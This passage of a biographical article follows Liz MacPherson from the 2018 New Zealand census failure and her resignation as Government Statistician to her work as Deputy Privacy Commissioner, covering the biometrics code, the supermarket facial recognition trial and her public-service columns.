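Jack and Graziadei thought the basic design was sound and recommended keeping it for 2023, with changes. The online form was secure and easy to use, and more than 80 percent of the forms received came through it. They also praised the publicity, the new address register, the use of outside contractors and the agency's recovery from the earthquake. They rejected the argument that the census had been significantly underfunded, although they thought a larger reserve would have been wise. Jacinda Ardern, the Prime Minister, had blamed the previous National government for cutting the census's funding and moving it online.

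They mainly criticised governance and leadership within the census programme. There were too many boards, with confused roles. Managers tracked whether each project met its milestones but did not map which tasks depended on others, so senior people could not easily see how one delay would cause another. The census team made important decisions without referring them upwards, and its reports were too optimistic. Statisticians and experienced field staff raised concerns about the lack of paper forms and personal contact, with little effect. The executive in charge of the programme changed several times.

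Most of this criticism concerned people below MacPherson, and the review does not show that she approved the removal of paper. But she was legally accountable for the census and chaired the agency's top investment committee. The executive team's minutes record only four updates on the census between September 2016 and July 2018. Outside reviewers had repeatedly recommended that the agency manage risks and dependencies better.

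Jack and Graziadei also called for an independent body of four or five members to advise the Government Statistician on ethics, privacy and security when Stats NZ used alternative data. The body would publish an annual report. The Data Ethics Advisory Group had begun only weeks earlier, but it served agencies across government. The census repair work had shown the need for such advice, because Stats NZ had used records from the IDI, its linked research database, to count people who had never returned a form.

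### The resignation

MacPherson resigned on 13 August 2019, the day the review came out. "I take full responsibility for the shortfalls identified in the report," she said in a statement from Stats NZ. She said the agency had been "too optimistic", had relied too heavily on the online census, had lacked robust contingency plans and had failed its Treaty partners, and that staff had not escalated problems. She also said that "we didn't make it easy enough for everyone to take part". At a press conference she called the missing iwi data "a significant loss and one that I regret deeply", according to The Spinoff's *Cheat sheet* (2019).

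Peter Hughes, the State Services Commissioner, supported her decision but asked her to stay until Christmas because she was "the best person to finish the remediation work". Shaw (2019) added in his statement, *Population data is better in 2018 Census than previously*, that she should continue her work with iwi on their data needs.

Jian Yang, National's statistics spokesperson, agreed that MacPherson should go but said that Shaw should have asked the agency more questions and that she should not be his scapegoat. Shaw replied that he was one of six ministers involved and that the review had clearly found that none of them could have done anything differently, according to RNZ's *Head of Stats NZ Liz MacPherson resigns over botched census* (2019).

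The review partly supports Shaw. He became minister in October 2017, after the reduced rehearsal and the order for paper, and the law left methods to the Statistician. Briefings before census day focused on technology and were too optimistic. But Jack and Graziadei said it was unclear whether ministers had fully understood the risks, which leaves open Yang's point about asking more questions.

Pundit's *What Can We Learn from the 2018 Census Debacle?* criticised the Commission for renewing MacPherson's term when most of the problems were already known. The article argued that keeping her on until December would delay the recovery of public trust, but that the Commission probably had no choice because the review reflected badly on her whole executive team. It traced the failure to the appointment of a "generic manager" and said that the agency's top two tiers contained no professional statisticians.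 The review recommended putting the Chief Methodologist, the senior statistical expert, on the executive team.

MacPherson left at the end of 2019, about 20 months before her second term was due to end. The Commission announced Mark Sowden as her successor on 17 December, and he started on 21 January 2020. Sowden had run the Chief Data Steward work under her, but his earlier senior posts were at the Treasury and the Ministry for the Environment, so the job again went to someone with a background in general management and policy.

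### The repaired dataset

Stats NZ published the first results on 23 September 2019. It had added people found in administrative records to the census data and filled in missing details from those records, the 2013 census and statistical estimates. MacPherson had set up an outside panel of eight experts to judge the work and intended the panel to publish its reports unedited, according to a Stats NZ press release quoted in StatsChat's *Census 2018 data quality* (2020).

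The 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel endorsed the statistical methods. It rated the national figures for age and sex as very high quality and was confident in the Māori descent figures used to set electorates. It rated the ethnicity data as moderate quality, while Stats NZ had rated it high. The panel said that Stats NZ had not met its Treaty obligations on iwi data, and questioned whether the public would accept such extensive use of administrative records without proper consultation.

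Data that only a census form could supply was weaker. The 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel (2020) agreed with Stats NZ that the data on speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, was poor. Comparing it with the 2013 data would show a large rise in speakers caused by the methods used to repair the 2018 data. Stats NZ first rated its data on families and households as very poor, then raised some of those ratings in December 2019. The panel urged it to explain why.

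Shaw had said in August that the repaired census covered 98.6 percent of the population, better than in 2013. Coverage includes people added from other records, so it can be high even when the response rate is low. The 98.6 percent was an interim estimate, and Stats NZ's *Post-enumeration survey 2018* (2020), a follow-up survey to find out whom the census had missed, put coverage at 97.4 percent, with a likely range of 97.1 to 97.7. The figure for 2013 was 97.6 percent, so the survey did not support Shaw's claim of an overall improvement. Coverage of Māori rose from 93.9 to 95.6 percent, although changes in method make the comparison uncertain.

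Stats NZ again combined census forms with administrative records in 2023. That census covered 98.9 percent of the population, the highest share since measurement began in 1996, according to Stats NZ's *2023 Census Counts Nearly 99 Percent Of The Population*.

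## At the privacy regulator and the public servants' institute, 2020 to 2026

About three months after leaving Stats NZ, MacPherson went to work for the Privacy Commissioner, John Edwards, with whom she had issued the 2018 data principles. He had asked her to help his office bring in a new Privacy Act. In early 2026, after almost six years there, she said on *The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast*, an American interview series, that she had intended to stay for only a year.

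### What the regulator can do

The Privacy Act 2020 applies to nearly every organisation in New Zealand that collects personal information, including private businesses, so it reaches much further than MacPherson's mandate as Chief Data Steward. The Act has 13 principles on matters such as collection, accuracy, security and retention. She explained on the podcast that, unlike many privacy laws, it does not depend on consent. An organisation must have a lawful purpose connected with its work and must need the information for that purpose. More sensitive information requires stronger safeguards.

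Unlike most department heads, the Privacy Commissioner holds an independent statutory position for a five-year term, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *OPC welcomes announcement of new Privacy Commissioner*. After consultation, the Commissioner can also issue codes that have the force of law and modify the Act's principles for a particular kind of information. MacPherson called this power "quite extraordinary".

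The Office of the Privacy Commissioner has less leverage over an organisation that won't cooperate. In case note PBN/3886 (2026), staff were following up a privacy breach when they noticed that the organisation's privacy policies came from overseas law and did not make clear who was collecting the information. When the organisation stopped replying, the office made an adverse comment, a formal criticism, to the organisation's parent company and accrediting body.

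Michael Webster, the current Commissioner, wants stronger enforcement powers. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *When it comes to privacy, New Zealand needs to lift its game* (2026), he said compliance with the Act remained too low. In a survey his office ran that year, 73 percent of respondents supported large court-ordered fines for serious breaches and 70 percent supported a power to audit organisations. The survey did not test whether these measures would improve compliance.

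### Assistant, then Deputy Commissioner

MacPherson started a one-year appointment as Assistant Commissioner for policy and operations in April 2020, taking over from Jon Duffy. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner said in its announcement that it had to change its organisation and processes as well as implement the new Act. Edwards said he could not think of anyone better suited to help. MacPherson was also the office's chief operating officer, so her job was again partly managerial.

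The Governor-General appointed her Deputy Privacy Commissioner for one year from 24 November 2021, according to the *New Zealand Gazette*'s *Appointment of Deputy Privacy Commissioner* (2021). She was the first person to hold the statutory post. Edwards was about to leave, and the deputy could perform all the Commissioner's functions while there was no Commissioner. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner said it needed the appointment to maintain its staff's delegated authority during the search for a successor.

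Webster, previously Secretary of the Cabinet, took over on 5 July 2022, so the vacancy lasted a little over seven months at most. When the government announced his appointment, MacPherson gave a routine statement of welcome on the office's behalf. There is little public evidence of how she used the Commissioner's powers during the vacancy.

Her one-year term was due to end in November 2022. An undated speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which lists talks she gave in 2023, describes the five-year reappointment as recent. The new term therefore probably began in late 2022 or in 2023 and would run until late 2027 or 2028.

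MacPherson leads four teams, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *About OPC*: compliance and enforcement, capability and guidance, policy, and investigations and dispute resolution. A general manager runs corporate services and a general counsel handles legal advice. Most of the office's regulatory work therefore comes under MacPherson, but the Commissioner, Webster, makes the formal decisions, including the biometrics code and the finding on supermarket facial recognition.

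### The biometrics code

Biometric information describes a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or the way they walk. In 2021 the office became concerned that biometric systems would soon be cheap and routine. MacPherson imagined a supplier offering a buyer "a side of biometrics" with a camera. After position papers and four rounds of consultation, the Biometric Processing Privacy Code took effect for new uses in November 2025. Organisations already using biometrics had until August 2026 to comply.

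The code covers verification (checking that people are who they say they are), identification (looking for one person among many) and categorisation (inferring something about a person, such as their mood or a medical condition).

Before using biometrics, an organisation has to establish that the system serves a lawful purpose, that it works, and that no reasonable alternative with less privacy risk would work about as well. It must also weigh the benefits against the risks, then adopt safeguards and tell people about the system before collecting their information. If it lacks evidence that the system works, it can run a trial.

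The code also restricts attempts to infer people's emotions, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions mostly for health and safety. MacPherson gave the example of her brother, who drives large tankers. His employer could use a camera to detect fatigue, because a driver who falls asleep endangers everyone on the road. Age estimation may also be acceptable for enforcing an age limit, if it is accurate.

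Unlike the voluntary Algorithm Charter, the code is binding, but an organisation still makes the first assessment itself. It must be able to prove its case "if we came and looked", as MacPherson put it, so how well this works will depend on how often the office checks.

Webster has taken a similar approach to artificial intelligence (AI) more generally. In November 2026 he said organisations could adopt AI with governance that kept sensitive personal information inside their own databases, but that they often considered privacy only after buying the technology. In Tukaki's *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data, AI* (2026), a report for the Māori broadcaster Waatea News, Webster said protecting privacy had to go together with recognising Māori perspectives on data.

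The Act also has limits when it comes to smart glasses, which can record video and use an AI app to describe what the wearer sees. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner sets expectations about smart glasses* (2026), Webster said wearers should tell people they are filming, because a flashing light is not enough. But the Act generally exempts personal and domestic use unless it is "highly offensive", so Webster was mostly asking wearers to be courteous.

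### Facial recognition in supermarkets

The option of a trial came out of the office's work with Foodstuffs North Island, a cooperative whose supermarkets have separate owners. According to MacPherson, some owners had installed facial recognition without much thought, to deal with crime. When the cooperative found out, it approached the office, which told those stores to stop while the office and the cooperative worked through the risks.

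Foodstuffs could not show that the technology would reduce violence, because the company had not properly tested it and there was little useful evidence from overseas. Webster recommended a trial and ran an inquiry alongside it. An independent evaluator would judge whether the technology worked.

The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Cameras scanned everyone who came in, and software compared each face with a watchlist of people who had behaved in a seriously harmful way. The watchlist excluded under-18s and people considered vulnerable. When the software found a possible match, two trained staff members were supposed to check it before anyone approached the shopper.

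According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the system scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat scans of the same person, and deleted 99.999 percent of them within a minute. It produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches. Roughly three in ten alerts were not confirmed, so shoppers depended heavily on staff checks of the alerts.

The checks sometimes failed. Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reported that two people were harmed after being misidentified. MacPherson described a case where staff accused a Māori woman of being someone else and of doing things she had not done. The fully trained staff were not in the store at the time. Foodstuffs raised the software's match threshold from 90 to 92.5 percent and improved its watchlist images, alert checks and training. The inquiry recorded no harmful incidents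 after that.

MacPherson said the trial should have tested only effectiveness, with every other safeguard already in place, but it also exposed weak safeguards. Mary Sagen, a critic of the technology, pointed out that the inquiry had faulted Foodstuffs for not checking the quality of its watchlist images before the trial. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, she says this failure contributed to one of the serious misidentifications.

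Webster published his findings on 4 June 2025. He concluded that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act because its safeguards reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one. He also found that the technology had reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence. His decision applied only to the trial, and he wanted further improvements before Foodstuffs used the system permanently or in more stores.

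One of Webster's reservations was that the software came from overseas and its makers had not trained it on New Zealand's population, so he could not be completely confident that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly. Foodstuffs said the developer had used data that included Polynesian and Indigenous Australian people. But Consumer NZ said the trial had not recorded the ethnicity of the people it misidentified, which makes it difficult to tell whether the software was biased.

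Sagen argued that the error count was also too low. Media reports had mentioned 13 failures of the checking process, but the inquiry report listed another 104 cases in which store records were incomplete or unclear. She counted all 117 as potential failures, which would be nearly 7 percent of the 1,736 alerts, compared with less than 1 percent for the 13 alone. Most of the 117 are gaps in the records, though, and some of those shoppers may have been correctly identified. The true rate is unknown because Foodstuffs kept poor records.

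Her criticism of the trial's design is stronger. Foodstuffs had planned to compare its 25 trial stores with others that did not use the technology, but the comparison stores stopped reporting regularly. The evaluator had to rely more on changes over time, which makes it harder to rule out other causes of a fall in violence and to show that a less intrusive measure would not have worked. The legal case for necessity depends partly on showing the latter.

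Sagen also questioned whether the reviewers were independent enough. Foodstuffs paid the evaluator, and the Commissioner's office had proposed the trial that it later judged. Only 67 percent of surveyed customers knew that their store was using facial recognition. Sagen concluded that continued use was unlawful. Her evidence justifies the narrow scope of Webster's decision, but it does not prove that continued use was unlawful, since the Act does not require consent and Webster weighed the safeguards as a whole.

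### MacPherson's case for safeguards

Drawing on the trial, MacPherson said on the podcast that facial recognition is not "plug and play", because its accuracy depends on the cameras, lighting, watchlist and staff. She said stores need rules on who goes on the watchlist and how long they stay there, and shoppers need a way to challenge mistakes. She also said that there was "no set and forget" and that organisations have to keep checking for errors and reviewing whether the system works. Few agencies had reported doing this when her office at the time reviewed government algorithms in 2018.

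MacPherson rejected the common complaint that privacy law holds back innovation. She said that cars could go faster only once they had good brakes, and that organisations likewise need guardrails to innovate quickly and safely. This resembles her argument at Stats NZ that safeguards make wide use of data possible. The analogy works best where people can withhold information or take their business elsewhere. It is less convincing when an organisation profits from intrusive use and its customers have little choice. Penalties matter in those cases, and she called for "reinforcing systems of incentives, penalties, and education".

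At Stats NZ she had wanted to bring more data together, but as a regulator she advises organisations to ask first whether they need to collect it at all. She calls retention "the sleeping giant of cybersecurity", because large breaches often expose records that the organisation should have deleted. One recreation centre charged local people less than visitors, and its staff photographed and stored driver's licences and other documents when they could have just looked at proof of address. The centre moved to a new computer system and forgot about the files, and hackers later broke into the old one.

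She advises putting the person at the centre of the response to a breach. She suggests treating personal information as a *taonga* (Māori for "treasure").

*Closing General Session* (2026) lists her as a speaker on the office's current work and coming priorities at the IAPP's Sydney summit on 4 December 2026. It does not record what she said.

### President of the public servants' institute

Alongside her work at the regulator, MacPherson led the Institute of Public Administration New Zealand, which changed its name to Hāpai Public in 2024. *Public Administration Across the Ditch*, an article from the institute's Australian counterpart, IPAA, describes her as interim president in April 2020. The institute runs events and publishes a journal, *Public Sector*. According to Hāpai Public's *Public Sector Journal 48.1* (2025), 92 percent of public servants belong to the institute through their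 employers.

Her columns in the journal often defended political neutrality. In IPANZ's *Public Sector Journal 46.1* (2023), she argued that neutral officials can build trust with successive ministers, who are then more willing to hear unwelcome advice. She did not think neutrality meant being bland or reluctant to speak up. She warned of what happens when officials lose some of their neutrality, using Robodebt as her example. That unlawful Australian scheme used automated calculations to claim welfare debts, but she did not discuss the automation.

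She also called New Zealand's public service the last politically neutral one in the Westminster system. She gave no evidence for this, and British law also requires civil servants to be impartial. In a survey of 771 New Zealand public servants, published in the same issue, only about a fifth thought their service had become less neutral, although the sample was not representative.

In Hāpai Public's *Public Sector Journal 48.2* (2025), she applied the argument to the appointment of department heads. Ministers can say what they want a selection panel to focus on and suggest outside members for it. The Public Service Commissioner or a deputy chairs the panel, which recommends a candidate to the Minister for the Public Service. The minister refers the name to the Governor-General, who accepts or declines it on the advice of ministers and can also direct the panel's chair to appoint someone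 else. MacPherson knew of no case where that had happened.

She thought this balance was "about right". Ministers with no influence might distrust their department heads and seek advice elsewhere, but a department head who owed the job to a minister would have less reason to challenge that minister.

Her next column, in Hāpai Public's *Public Sector Journal 48.3* (2025), was about the independence of the Government Statistician, her former office. The Public Service Commissioner or a deputy appoints the Statistician directly, without the steps that involve ministers. A bill before Parliament proposed to move the rules for this appointment from the Public Service Act to the Data and Statistics Act. MacPherson wrote soon after President Trump had sacked the head of the US labour statistics agency over weak job figures. She acknowledged that the change might seem minor, but said that even small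 changes signal priorities and that she had yet to see a clear reason for this one. She did not say that it would give ministers control of the appointment.

She was blunter about the agencies at the centre of government. In her autumn 2025 column, she blamed them for the elaborate coordination arrangements that the Public Service Commissioner was now criticising. Her list of these included "system leaders", the kind of role she had held as Chief Data Steward. She said the central agencies tended to step in only after something had failed, and that "managing the narrative" afterwards did not improve accountability.

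MacPherson was still writing as president in spring 2025, but Jo Cribb now holds the position.
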